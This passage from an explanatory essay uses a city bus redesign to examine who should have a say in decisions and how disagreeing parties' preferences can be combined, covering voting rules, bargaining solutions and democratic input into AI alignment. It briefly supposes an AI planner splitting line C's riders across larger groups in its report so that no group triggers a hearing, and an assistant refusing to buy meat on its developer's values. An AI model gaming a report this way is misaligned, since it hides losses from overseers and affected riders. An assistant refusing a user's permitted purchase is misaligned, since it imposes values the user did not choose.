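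Lagerspetz's own objection is that people vote on trivial interests, mistakes and old prejudices rather than by tossing coins. If the 200,000 taxpayers voted on Plan 1 and split 51% to 49%, their margin would be 4,000 votes, four times the number of riders on line C. A group that wants to govern itself therefore needs some power to keep others out.

### Everyone subjected

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone whom a decision binds or coerces. Lagerspetz illustrates it with Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should be able to enter the legislature. This principle is clearer than the all-affected principle, because a law normally specifies whom it binds.

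It gives an odd result for Plan 1. The parking ban binds the residents of Mill Road, and the city compels its taxpayers to pay. The drivers have to work the new shifts, though only under a contract, and they could resign. Nobody orders the riders on line C to do anything, but their journeys take longer. Riders who live in the city can vote in its elections because they are subject to its government, but this gives them no special claim over Plan 1. A taxpayer who loses a euro a year would therefore have a better claim to be consulted than a rider who loses about 104 hours.

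Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, suggest treating the all-subjected principle as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it anyway. The bus example supports them, since being coerced is a serious way of being affected but not the only one.

The all-subjected principle doesn't necessarily keep the electorate small either, as Goodin argues in "Proximity Principle, Adieu" (in *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, Fung and Gray, 2024). Many states claim the right to punish foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so on this principle those foreigners should have a say in at least those laws.

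The same chapter explains why a city boundary feels like a natural place to stop. People who live close together tend to deal with one another more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty than people who live far apart. Goodin argues that these dealings are what matter and that nearness is only a rough guide to them. For instance, a commuter from the next town who drives to the edge of the city and takes line C to work loses as much as any other rider, but she can't vote in the city's elections.

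### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose giving people different degrees of power rather than simply including or excluding them: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." Everyone with a stake, and no one else, gets some power. Their main reason is that equal power can be disrespectful. When votes are equal, people who hardly care about an outcome can outvote those whose lives it changes, which subjects the second group to the will of the first.

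On the view that people's power over a decision should depend on their stakes in it, stakes are the decision's effects on how well a person's life goes, so strong feelings about it aren't enough to earn extra power. Power here means mainly formal power, such as votes and vetoes. An expert who persuades people with good reasons can legitimately have more influence than her stake would justify, because those people still use their own judgement.

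If minutes measured the riders' stakes, their shares of power would be:

| Riders | Share under equal votes | Minutes at stake per day | Share in proportion to stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 60% | 60,000 | 65.9% |
| Line B | 30% | 6,000 | 6.6% |
| Line C | 10% | 25,000 | 27.5% |

Line C's share nearly triples, but line A's share is still enough to approve the plan. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that if votes are weighted this way and everyone votes for her own interests, the option with the larger weighted total always wins. Voting is still useful because an authority may know how much people have at stake without knowing which option they prefer. Some residents of Mill Road, for example, may welcome a bus.

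Minutes are a poor measure, however, because a minute lost by a nurse who would arrive late for every shift counts the same as one lost by a pensioner on an outing. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a measure tied to a theory of social justice, which can give extra weight to people who are badly off. Line C would outweigh the other two lines if each minute lost there counted for more than 2.64 minutes gained elsewhere (66,000 ÷ 25,000). That weight is plausible if many of its riders are poor and have no car. Whoever chooses the measure of stakes may therefore also be choosing the result.

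Some philosophers object to unequal votes altogether. Niko Kolodny holds that "if a procedure gives anyone a say, it should give everyone an equal say", because otherwise some citizens would rank above others. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* defends unequal votes against this objection when they reflect unequal stakes. One point in its favour is that nobody would rank above others for long. A rider with extra weight in a decision about line C would have almost none in a decision about the schools, unless she had children there.

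### Nozick's objection

Robert Nozick rejected the starting point of all these views in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In one of his examples, four men propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will affect all of them deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. In another, a man lends his bus to a group of people for a year, and they arrange their lives around it. When he asks for it back, his decision matters a great deal to them, but the bus is still his. Nozick concludes that being affected by someone else's choice, even seriously, needn't give you a say in it, because what matters is who has the right to choose.

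The marriage case is a real problem for the broadest versions of the all-affected principle, which would give a woman's suitors a vote on whom she marries. Brighouse and Fleurbaey explain personal freedoms as protection for choices in which only one person has a stake, but the suitors clearly have one too. Restricting the principle to essential interests works better, because a vote would take away the woman's control over her own life, while her refusal leaves each man in control of his.

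A say can also be much less than a vote. Each suitor had a say, since he could propose and make his case. Nozick's examples are therefore strong objections to giving affected people a vote or a veto, but weaker objections to hearing them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly read an earlier critic, Carl Cohen, as arguing mostly against equal power for everyone concerned, which is a stronger demand than some power for each.

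The borrowed bus is an imperfect analogy for the transport manager's position, because a private owner may do as he likes with his own vehicle. The transport authority holds its buses for the public and buys them partly with the riders' fares, so its ownership doesn't settle how it should treat the riders. Nozick's reply would have more force if a private company ran the network, though perhaps not much more if that company ran the only buses in the city.

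Nozick's view leads to a rights-based test, which counts someone as a relevant party if the plan would infringe one of her rights. A driver whose contract guarantees eleven hours of rest between shifts would count if the new timetable gave him nine. So would a homeowner on Mill Road whose front garden the city wants for a bus stop. Both can refuse, a power the all-affected principle doesn't give them. But riders don't normally have a right to a particular timetable, so the test leaves them out even though they lose the most.

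| Test | Line C riders | Drivers | Mill Road residents | Taxpayers | Next town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority or ownership | No | No | No | Through the council | No |
| Affected by Plan 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | No, apart from commuters |
| Affected by any possible plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subjected to the plan | Only to the city's general authority | By contract | By the parking ban | By the tax | No |
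| Proportional stakes | Large share each | Depends on the shifts | Moderate share each | Tiny share each | None, unless the link is an option |
| Holding an infringed right | Rarely | If the plan breaks a contract | If it takes their property | No | No |

None of these tests is enough alone. The rights test identifies people who should be able to refuse, and the all-affected principle, with a threshold, identifies people who should at least be heard. Proportional stakes help decide how much weight to give each person. Authority is still needed because someone has to be responsible for the final decision.

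### When to hand a decision over

An organisation that could act alone may want a more practical rule for when it shouldn't. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) think the moral case for handing a decision to a democratic process is stronger when the decision harms or benefits outsiders, those people can't easily or reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. They offer these conditions as broad guidance and don't claim the list is complete. Their examples include decisions by AI systems that play a significant part in running large public infrastructure.

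Plan 1 meets the first condition, since the manager doesn't lose 25 minutes a day. Whether it meets the second depends on the rider, because only those with a car can leave line C, and they can do so only at some expense. Line C's 1,000 riders would together lose about 417 hours a day, so if each spent an hour on a consultation, it would take less time than they would lose under the plan in three days.

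Most AI-drafted plans would fail at least one condition. When an AI secretary moves a meeting, the other invitees bear some of the inconvenience and may be unable to avoid it, but the stakes are so small that a polite message is enough. A plan for someone's own holiday hardly affects outsiders.

### A public say in alignment

The planning system's developer may have shaped Plan 1 before the manager typed her request. The system has to weigh large losses for a few people against small gains for many, and the developer influences how it does so through training and instructions. The developer's choices would affect the plans of every city that uses the system. If the riders should have a say in Plan 1, perhaps the public should also have a say in the system's alignment, meaning the rules and values it follows.

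*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) compares leaving the choice of those rules to experts in ethics with letting the affected people decide. One argument for letting the public decide is that people know better than experts what is good for them. Another relies on Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, if 101 such voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

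Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence one another and may not be right more often than wrong. The Condorcet jury theorem assumes otherwise, and it could also be used to justify relying on a panel of experts. It also assumes that a correct answer exists, which is a problem for anyone who wants a vote because nobody can be sure that moral questions have one.

They find an argument from coercion more promising. An assistant might refuse to buy meat because its developer thinks eating it is wrong. If the user has no other practical way to shop, the developer has imposed its values on her, and because ethics is uncertain, it can't easily justify this by claiming that those values are correct. But if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, nobody has coerced her. Giving users a choice of differently aligned systems might therefore solve the problem without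 a public vote.

That solution works for users but not for affected third parties. A rider on line C can't switch to a planner that gives her interests more weight, because the transport authority chose the planner. Competition could even leave her worse off, since a principal who is free to choose could more easily pick a system that disregards outsiders' interests. The case for giving the public a say is therefore stronger for rules about harm to others than for rules about what users may do for themselves.

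For public decisions, Steingrüber and Baum ask what justifies the voting rules, since some people could reasonably reject even the assumption that votes should be equal. This is another form of the boundary problem. They also worry that people who disagree deeply would agree only on rules too minimal to regulate anything. Experts might answer the charge of arbitrariness by weighting each moral theory by how likely it seems and choosing the action with the highest weighted total. Steingrüber and Baum favour mixtures of expert judgement and public input, along with safeguards against any one system becoming unavoidable.

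Ovadya and colleagues are more optimistic about public decisions, though they agree that individuals should ideally make most choices about their own use of AI. They respond to the worry that democratic processes would slow AI down by saying that these processes can be slow and ineffective, but needn't be if people invest in improving them. That hope is reasonable, but a manager still wouldn't know how long a good process would take. They also argue that government regulation isn't enough on its own, because developers can act faster and know more about their systems.

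*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It argues that affected people and communities have a right to help set the aims, data practices and acceptable risks of AI systems, and that a right to complain afterwards is too little. One reason it gives is that the public produces the data on which the systems depend. Riders' ticket records did help to produce Plan 1, but supplying data isn't a good guide to who should have the most say in the plan. Line A's riders, who gain from it, probably supplied about six times as many records as line C's.

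### Being told, being heard, voting and refusing

A relevant party can be involved at four levels. She may be told about the plan before it takes effect. She may be heard, meaning that she can object and the decision-maker must consider what she says. She may have a vote that counts towards the result, or a veto that lets her stop the plan alone. Fung and Gray add that a rule can protect people who never speak, by requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect those people.

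Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, published in 1969, ranks involvement in eight steps from manipulation up to citizen control. She classed informing and consultation as forms of tokenism. Mushkani and colleagues use the term "participation-washing" for inviting people to take part without giving them real influence. A hearing on Plan 1 held after the city has printed the timetables would be an example.

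Ovadya and colleagues distinguish more finely, by how much power an organisation has given up. At level 0 it decides alone. At level 1 it asks for the public's views and interprets them as it likes. At level 2 the public process produces a complete decision, which takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand. At level 3 the result is binding if it is feasible and within the scope of the question. At level 4 the organisation also commits itself to start a binding process whenever certain conditions are met, and at level 5 democratic bodies control when and how these processes run.

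Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans for principles that an AI system should follow. It used the principles to train a research model, and used one of them in training a released model. Ovadya and colleagues place this exercise at level 1. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on the company's platforms, reaches level 4 for individual posts, because Meta has to follow its rulings, and level 1 for its wider policy advice. But the board wasn't designed to represent the public, so a high level doesn't by itself make a decision democratic.

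More formal power is not always more useful to the people who have it. If all the riders voted on Plan 1 according to their interests, line C's riders would lose by 9,000 to 1,000, and the manager could then claim that the riders had approved the plan. A hearing might help line C's riders more, because they could explain that the new timetable misses the start of the hospital's morning shift, and the manager could have the system revise the timetable.

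A veto has the opposite problem. If every rider had one, the city could probably never change a bus route, and people who do badly under the current network would be stuck with it indefinitely. It makes more sense to reserve vetoes for people whose rights the plan would infringe, such as the driver who would lose his guaranteed rest. Riders on line C should get at least an early hearing, with a written reply and a real chance of changing the plan. Mill Road's residents should get a hearing too, but telling the taxpayers about the plan is probably enough.

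### Who draws up the list

All of this assumes a list of the parties. The principal usually draws it up, and an AI system may well write the first draft. Either may leave people out, by choice or by oversight. The manager wants her network approved and would find it easier to consult line A. The planning system works from ticket records, so it has detailed data on people who ride but none on the next town or on people who would ride if a bus came near them.

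A designer who hasn't said where a system will operate can't have said much about whom it will affect. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) surveyed 112 papers on using AI agents for social good and found that 82 of them (73%) named no geographic setting. Papers on health or the physical environment named one 37% to 40% of the time, but papers on institutions and social policy, where local law and politics matter most, did so only 13% of the time. The survey classified papers from their titles and abstracts alone, with the help of two language models, so some may have named a setting in the full text. Only a quarter of the papers reported any real-world use or trial, and a purely conceptual system may not need a location yet.

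The choice of question matters as much as the choice of people. In Ovadya and colleagues' scheme, a democratic process starts from a remit, the question it has to answer, and a population, from which it draws its participants. At level 1 the organisation chooses the remit and decides whether to ask at all. If the manager asks "Should Plan 1 start in September or January?", she can consult every rider in the city and still learn nothing about whether it should start. This is an example of Goodin's fifth step, because the person who sets the options has already decided whose interests are at stake.

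A trigger fixed in advance, as at level 4, would leave less of this to her judgment. The city could rule that if any plan adds more than ten minutes a day to a group of riders' travel time, those riders get a hearing, regardless of the manager's opinion or the system's output. The rule would work best if somebody other than the planner calculated the added time. Otherwise the system could spread line C's riders across several larger groups in its report, and no group's average would reach ten minutes.

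The manager can also publish the list with her reasons for leaving groups out, and let people add themselves. That would help the commuter from the next town, who could add herself even if the city has no record that she takes line C. It wouldn't help people who never hear of the plan, or future riders and others who can't speak for themselves. A second AI system, instructed to look only for groups that the first one missed, might help here. But if it used the same ticket records, it would probably miss the same people, so someone should also ask the drivers, who see who is waiting at the stops.

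Somebody still has to make the final decision about who is on the list, and no procedure can remove the boundary problem entirely. A city council is a sensible choice for Plan 1, because it already has authority over the transport manager and less reason to protect her plan. But it answers to voters who live in the city, so it may be slow to notice the commuter. Fung and Gray's tripwire is useful in such cases. If the commuter complains about a loss that nobody recorded, the council has a reason to correct the list as well as answer her complaint.

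## Deciding when the parties disagree

Even if the city council draws up a good list of the people Plan 1 affects and asks all of them, the riders won't agree, because 9,000 of them gain and 1,000 lose. The council needs a rule for turning their answers into one decision. To compare the usual rules, we assume that each rider votes for a plan that shortens her journey and against one that lengthens it.

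| Rule | What a plan needs | Plan 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Everyone's approval | Fails, with 1,000 against |
| Majority | More than half the riders | Passes with 90% |
| Two-thirds supermajority | At least 66.7% of the riders | Passes with 90% |
| Votes weighted by stake | More than half the minutes at stake | Passes with 72.5% |
| Veto for rights-holders | No objection from anyone whose rights it infringes | Fails if, say, it breaks a driver's contract |
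| Largest total benefit | A higher total than any alternative | Beats the current network by 41,000 minutes |
| Bargaining | No loss for anyone compared with the baseline | Fails, because line C loses |

A majority vote counts a two-minute gain on line B as heavily as a 25-minute loss on line C. A supermajority protects only minorities large enough to block a plan, and line C's riders could block Plan 1 only if the threshold were above 90%. Weighting the votes by minutes gained or lost, in the spirit of Brighouse and Fleurbaey, gives 66,000 minutes in favour out of 91,000, or 72.5%. Plan 1 would therefore pass if the council either weighted the votes or required a three-quarters majority, but not if it did both.

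A veto helps only the people who hold one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer who asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that can produce copyrighted stories. Most say yes, but the developer might still let copyright holders refuse. One justification is that respecting other people includes taking their ownership claims seriously. Another is that everyone would want such a rule once they understood its costs and benefits. The second justification could also support protections that don't depend on existing rights. For example, a rider who doesn't know which line she will need in five years might want a rule against losses of 25 minutes a day.

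### Why unanimity fails in large groups

Under unanimity, line C's riders could protect themselves by voting no. But the rule also blocks plans that hardly anyone opposes. If each party independently approves a plan with probability 0.99, the chance that all n parties approve is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 parties and 0.00004 for 1,000. For a plan to have an even chance of passing with 1,000 parties, each would have to approve with probability 0.9993.

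Neighbours talk to each other and ride the same buses, so they tend to approve or refuse together rather than independently. This makes the real chance of unanimity somewhat higher than these figures. But slightly relaxing the rule raises the plan's chance of passing far more. If only 98% of the 1,000 parties must approve, the same plan passes more than 99% of the time.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock explained in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) why a sensible person might accept less than unanimity. She faces external costs, which other people's actions impose on her and which she can't control, and decision-making costs, which are the time and effort she spends reaching agreement. Requiring more people to agree lowers external costs, which reach zero at unanimity, but raises decision-making costs. She should choose the rule with the lowest total cost.

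The figures below are invented, and show what one rider might expect over ten years of decisions about the buses.

| Riders who must agree | Hours lost to decisions she opposed | Hours spent reaching agreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Three-quarters | 25 | 20 | 45 |
| Nine in ten | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| All | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

This rider should prefer a three-quarters rule. If the decisions could also make her lose her home, the first column of hours might be 600, 500, 200 and 0, and the best rule would be nine in ten. For this reason, Buchanan and Tullock recommend near-unanimity in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* for decisions that change property or human rights, and looser rules for most other public business. They find nothing special about a simple majority, because 51% would be the best rule in general only if one of the two costs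 changed abruptly at the halfway point, and they see no reason why it should.

Group size also matters. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, compares a community of 100 voters, where a majority is 51 people, with a community of 1,000, where it is 501. The smaller community can use a stricter rule, so the chapter favors having each decision made by the smallest unit that contains most of the decision's effects. The riders on one line could decide where its stops go, but they couldn't redesign its timetable alone, because the lines share buses and drivers.

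The argument holds only if people choose the rule before they know which side of later decisions they will be on. A rider who expects to win some and lose some can accept being outvoted now and then. If line C serves a poor district on the edge of the city, its riders may lose in every redesign and know this beforehand. Buchanan and Tullock concede that their analysis has little relevance to a society split into lasting blocs, one of which holds the advantage when the rules are made. They think this exception shouldn't be exaggerated as long as people can move between groups. But they also observe that divided communities have the most reason to want near-unanimity and are least able to sustain the bargaining it takes. Anyone who argues that everyone gains from majority rule in the long run therefore needs evidence that line C's riders sometimes win.

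Rae (1975) criticises the ideal of consensual decision, arguing that some vulnerability to other people's authority seems inescapable and that a universal right of consent is impossible. For example, if a single rider vetoes Plan 1, the city keeps running the current bus network, which line A's 6,000 riders haven't agreed to either.

### Hold-outs and compensation

Unanimity also gives each person a reason to refuse a plan she would otherwise accept. If the plan can't proceed without her, she can demand a large share of everyone else's gain in return for her consent. Buchanan and Tullock describe each voter under this rule as holding a monopoly over something essential, her consent. When the rule requires only a majority, the others can seek another voter's consent instead.

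Their example is a rule in some American cities that lets the owners of 20% of the nearby property block an exception to the zoning plan. A stubborn owner will hesitate to refuse compensation, because too few neighbours may join her protest. The council could apply the same rule to the riders of any line made worse by a redesign. At least 200 of line C's riders would then have to object to stop the plan, so one rider could not block it alone to demand a large payment.

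Compensation can win everyone's agreement to a plan that some would otherwise oppose. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock consider a factory whose smoke dirties the surrounding houses. If stopping the smoke is worth more to the residents than it costs the factory, the residents could pay the factory an amount that both sides would accept. They conclude that if no payment would satisfy both, the problem is "only apparent and not real". This conclusion is too hasty, because what residents will pay depends on their wealth, and a poor family may suffer badly from smoke that it can't afford to stop.

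Plan 1 passes their test in theory. If every rider values a minute at ten cents, each line C rider loses €2.50 a day, while each line A rider gains €1 and each line B rider gains 20 cents. The city could pay each line C rider €3 a day and raise the money by charging the others about 4.5 cents for each minute gained. Each line A rider would then be better off by 55 cents a day, each line B rider by 11 cents and each line C rider by 50 cents.

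The difficulty is finding out what a minute is worth to each rider. Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, analyse a group that taxes the winners from a change to compensate the losers. Winners have a reason to understate their gains, and losers to exaggerate their losses. The only deterrent is that a lie might block a plan they would have liked. That risk is serious in a group of five, but in a group of 10,000 one person's answer almost never changes the outcome, so lying does her no harm.

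Lehrer and Neeman prove that as the group grows, the outcome of any such procedure stops depending on what people want, provided the procedure ignores people's identities and uses only the spread of answers. Either the change shrinks to nothing or somebody has to accept it against her will. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, reached a similar conclusion earlier for yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's agreement. If each person's valuation is private and independent of the others', the probability of approving a worthwhile plan falls towards zero as the number of people grows.

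American oil fields show how costly this can be. When many owners drill into one field, each has a reason to pump too fast, and they would earn more by running the field as a single operation. Lehrer and Neeman cite research showing that in 1975, more than a century after the industry began, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas still weren't fully run this way, although almost everyone agreed that it was efficient.

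These results depend on how much of the information is private. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, shows that a large group can reach the efficient decision when its members' losses are related, as they might be for people living near the same polluting plant. His scheme compensates people who claim to be badly harmed only if everybody makes the same claim. Someone who is barely harmed thinks this very unlikely, so she expects to gain little by lying. The scheme is an ingenious answer to the earlier proofs but a poor model for a bus company, because the people who are badly harmed would nearly always receive nothing and very occasionally receive an enormous sum.

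Measuring the loss is more practical. The planning system can calculate from the timetables that line C's riders lose 25 minutes, so the city doesn't have to rely on what they report. How much those minutes matter to a particular rider remains private. The city could pay a flat rate per minute and accept that it will underpay the nurse and overpay the pensioner.

Offering money may also change how people see the request. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) studied this effect by asking people in Switzerland whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. According to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013), about 50% said yes, but only about 25% did when offered an annual payment worth six weeks of an average Swiss salary, probably because the payment made a civic duty seem like a sale. But a later randomised experiment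 by Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives reduced free-riding on the same issue and could help to overcome local opposition. Payment seems most likely to backfire where people would otherwise have agreed out of duty, and line C's riders have shown no sign that they would.

### Two more plans

So far the riders have had only Plan 1 and the current network to choose from. Suppose the council sends Plan 1 back and the system proposes two alternatives.

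| | Line A (6,000) | Line B (3,000) | Line C (1,000) | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | +10 minutes | +2 | −25 | +41,000 |
| Plan 2 | +6 | +1 | +1 | +40,000 |
| Plan 3 | +4 | +2 | +2 | +32,000 |

Plan 1 still has the largest total. It also beats Plan 2 by 9,000 votes to 1,000, since riders on lines A and B both prefer it. If each vote is weighted by the minutes that separate the two plans for that rider, Plan 1 wins by only 27,000 to 26,000. That margin of 1,000 is the difference between the two plans' totals.

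The usual method of training language models on ratings from many people also tends to favour Plan 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report a proof that the method is equivalent to a Borda count, in which an option scores a point each time a voter ranks it above another. If the riders ranked the three plans and the current network, and ties earned half a point, Plan 1 would score 25,500, Plan 2 17,000, Plan 3 16,500 and the current network 1,000. These scores reflect that line C's riders ranked Plan 1 last, but not that they would lose 25 minutes under it.

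The best-known argument for maximising the total comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and so do those of whoever decides for the group. Suppose also that when everyone prefers x to y, the decision-maker does too. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the decision-maker must then rank options by a weighted sum,

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

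where Uᵢ is the utility of person i and wᵢ a fixed weight. He argued separately for equal weights, on the ground that someone who might turn out to be any member of the group should give each of them the same chance.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to compare one person's utility with another's, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard as a serious weakness. This weakness undermines the case for Plan 1, because Plan 2 has the larger total if each minute on line C counts for just 4% more than a minute elsewhere. Nobody can measure the value of a bus rider's time that precisely, so the total is a very weak reason for the council to prefer Plan 1 to Plan 2.

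### The Nash product

Bargaining theory starts from what each party would have without an agreement. Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), worked out the case of two people who can both gain by cooperating. His solution extends to larger groups, and picks the option x with the largest product of gains,

N(x) = (u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (uₙ(x) − dₙ),

where uᵢ(x) is what person i gets under x and dᵢ is what she gets if there is no agreement. This is the Nash product, and dᵢ is her baseline. Only options that leave nobody below the baseline are eligible.

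Plan 1 is therefore excluded. The condition has to be explicit because a program that applied only the formula would rank Plan 1 first. Line C has 1,000 riders, and multiplying −25 by itself 1,000 times gives a positive number.

With each rider as a separate party, the products for the other plans are

Plan 2: 6⁶⁰⁰⁰ × 1³⁰⁰⁰ × 1¹⁰⁰⁰

Plan 3: 4⁶⁰⁰⁰ × 2³⁰⁰⁰ × 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

Both products are too large to read, but taking the 10,000th root gives a kind of average gain per rider, 2.93 minutes for Plan 2 and 3.03 for Plan 3. Plan 3 ranks higher, although its total gain is 8,000 minutes lower. The product changes in proportion to each rider's gain, so doubling the gains of 4,000 riders outweighs cutting the gains of 6,000 by a third.

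Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, which *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) restates. The order of the parties makes no difference, and neither does measuring one party's utility on a different scale. Removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice. It must also be impossible to improve on the solution for one party without making another worse off. Because of the scale condition, the council could count every minute on line C five times and Plan 3 would still beat Plan 2. The rule therefore avoids much of the difficulty in comparing people that affects the total.

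An egalitarian rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible, which favours Plan 3, where nobody gains less than two minutes. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced some of Nash's conditions and reached a rule that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope for. The fractions can't be exactly equal here, but the council could choose the plan whose lowest fraction is highest. If the most line A could hope for is the six minutes of Plan 2, Plan 3 wins, because it gives line A two-thirds of its best while Plan 2 gives lines B and C only half of theirs. If the council also counts the ten minutes line A would gain under Plan 1, Plan 2 wins, so Plan 1 can affect the result even though it is ineligible.

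*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that both the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions require a convex set of options, so the parties must be able to choose mixtures. The city could, for instance, run Plan 2 on two weekdays and Plan 3 on the other three. Average gains would be 4.8, 1.6 and 1.6 minutes, and the Nash product would be 3.09 per rider, higher than for either plan alone, though riders might dislike having two timetables.

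Plan 3 wins, but compared with Plan 2, it takes 12,000 minutes a day from line A to give 4,000 to the other lines. A small change in ridership would also reverse the result. If line A carried 6,400 of the 10,000 riders rather than 6,000, Plan 2 would have the larger product.

The rule does not favour the needy either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) works through an example in which two people divide a pie. One values each extra slice equally, while the other's utility is the square root of her share, so each extra slice benefits her less than the last. Nash's rule gives her a third of the pie, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her about 38%. In a model where the two take turns making offers, patience also increases bargaining power. People who urgently need a settlement are usually less patient, so they would tend to get less.

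### Choosing the baseline

The same paper describes the fallback as something that a designer "must specify and usually leaves implicit". In the bus example, the fallback has been the current network. Suppose instead that the transport manager announces that line C will close in January unless the riders accept a new plan, and that each line C rider would lose 30 minutes a day if it closed. Compared with closure, Plan 1 would save each of them five minutes a day.

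| | Gains over the current network (A, B, C) | Nash average | Gains if line C would close (A, B, C) | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10, 2, −25 | Ineligible | 10, 2, 5 | 5.76 |
| Plan 2 | 6, 1, 1 | 2.93 | 6, 1, 31 | 4.13 |
| Plan 3 | 4, 2, 2 | 3.03 | 4, 2, 32 | 4.00 |

The order is reversed, though none of the plans has changed. The totals rank the plans as before, because the new baseline adds the same 30,000 minutes to each. The bargaining rules' protection for losers therefore depends on who sets the baseline, and a manager who wants Plan 1 has a reason to predict a bleak future for line C. The closure belongs in the baseline if it is a real financial necessity but not if it is a threat, and the council should have somebody other than the manager check which it is.

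A poor starting proposal can mislead as well. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) is about AI agents that propose how to divide benefits among parties who may accept or refuse. It reports that people tend to agree on divisions that give everyone less than they could have had. An AI mediator that starts from such a division can't fix it by increasing everyone's gains by the same percentage, because the relative shares may be wrong too. The council had a similar problem when Plan 1 was the only proposal, and got better choices by asking for different plans.

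### The contractualist proposal

Each of these rules takes the riders' preferences as given and combines them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is the wrong aim for AI systems that serve many people. In their view, preferences can serve as proxies for people's values but shouldn't be the system's goal. They also think that nobody able to build a system that impartially maximised everyone's preferences would have an incentive to do so, and that such a system would concentrate a dangerous amount of power.

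"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that the people with a stake in an AI system should negotiate the standards it must follow, and that different kinds of system should have different standards. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should avoid harming others on its user's behalf. The paper calls this approach contractualist, after the tradition in moral philosophy that bases principles on agreement. The parties need to agree only on some requirements for how the system behaves, not on every detail of it or on how to rank all possible outcomes. For an AI system that plans bus service, one requirement might be that no group of riders loses more than ten minutes a day without compensation.

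They leave partly open what makes an agreement fair. On one view, everyone must gain compared with a fair starting position. They favour a more demanding view, on which the system's standards must be justifiable to each person on grounds that none could reasonably reject. They accept that mutual benefit isn't always possible and that an agreement to compensate someone for a harm can still be fair.

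The two views can recommend different plans. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) takes the first view and suggests the Nash product as a measure of mutual benefit, which points to Plan 3. To apply the second view, the council might compare the strongest complaint any individual has against each plan, measured by how much better she could have done under another. Under Plan 1, a rider on line C loses 25 minutes when she could have gained two, so her complaint is 27 minutes. The strongest complaints against Plans 2 and 3 both come from line A, at four and six minutes respectively, so Plan 2 is the hardest to reject. Both views rule out Plan 1, but a council that adopted contractualism would still have to choose between the two views.

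### When nobody agrees

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues anticipate the objection that the parties may never agree, and reply that the system could follow the standards people *would* agree to. They also argue that if a system hardly affects outsiders, each party could run its own and lose only the benefits of cooperating. They admit that disagreement is more dangerous when the effects on others are large, but hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards to avoid the worst outcomes. They add that agreeing on standards should be easier than agreeing on how to weigh everyone's preferences against each other.

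Using separate systems works for personal assistants but not for the buses, because the city has one network and line C's riders can't run their own. Hypothetical agreement can be used in every case, but somebody has to estimate it, and a system that simulates line C's side of the negotiation needs to be checked against real riders. Levine and colleagues defend such substitutes because real negotiation is slow and expensive. Their formula subtracts the cost of reaching a decision from its expected benefit, much as Buchanan and Tullock weighed the cost of agreement against the cost of being outvoted. That is a good reason to use a substitute when the decision is whether to move a bus stop, but a weaker one when 1,000 people stand to lose 104 hours a year each.

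A deeper objection is that people may not agree on standards either. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that even experts, such as moral philosophers and legal scholars, would not all agree on any list of values. Steingrüber and Baum add that an AI system must also respect non-moral reasons, and that doubts about how the different kinds of reason interact make the uncertainty worse. But people who disagree about the foundations of ethics often agree on particular rules. A utilitarian might accept the ten-minute limit for buses because large losses hurt more per minute, and a Kantian might accept it because it treats riders as people to whom the city owes a justification. They would probably find it harder to agree on whether the limit should be ten minutes or five, or on what counts as a group of riders.

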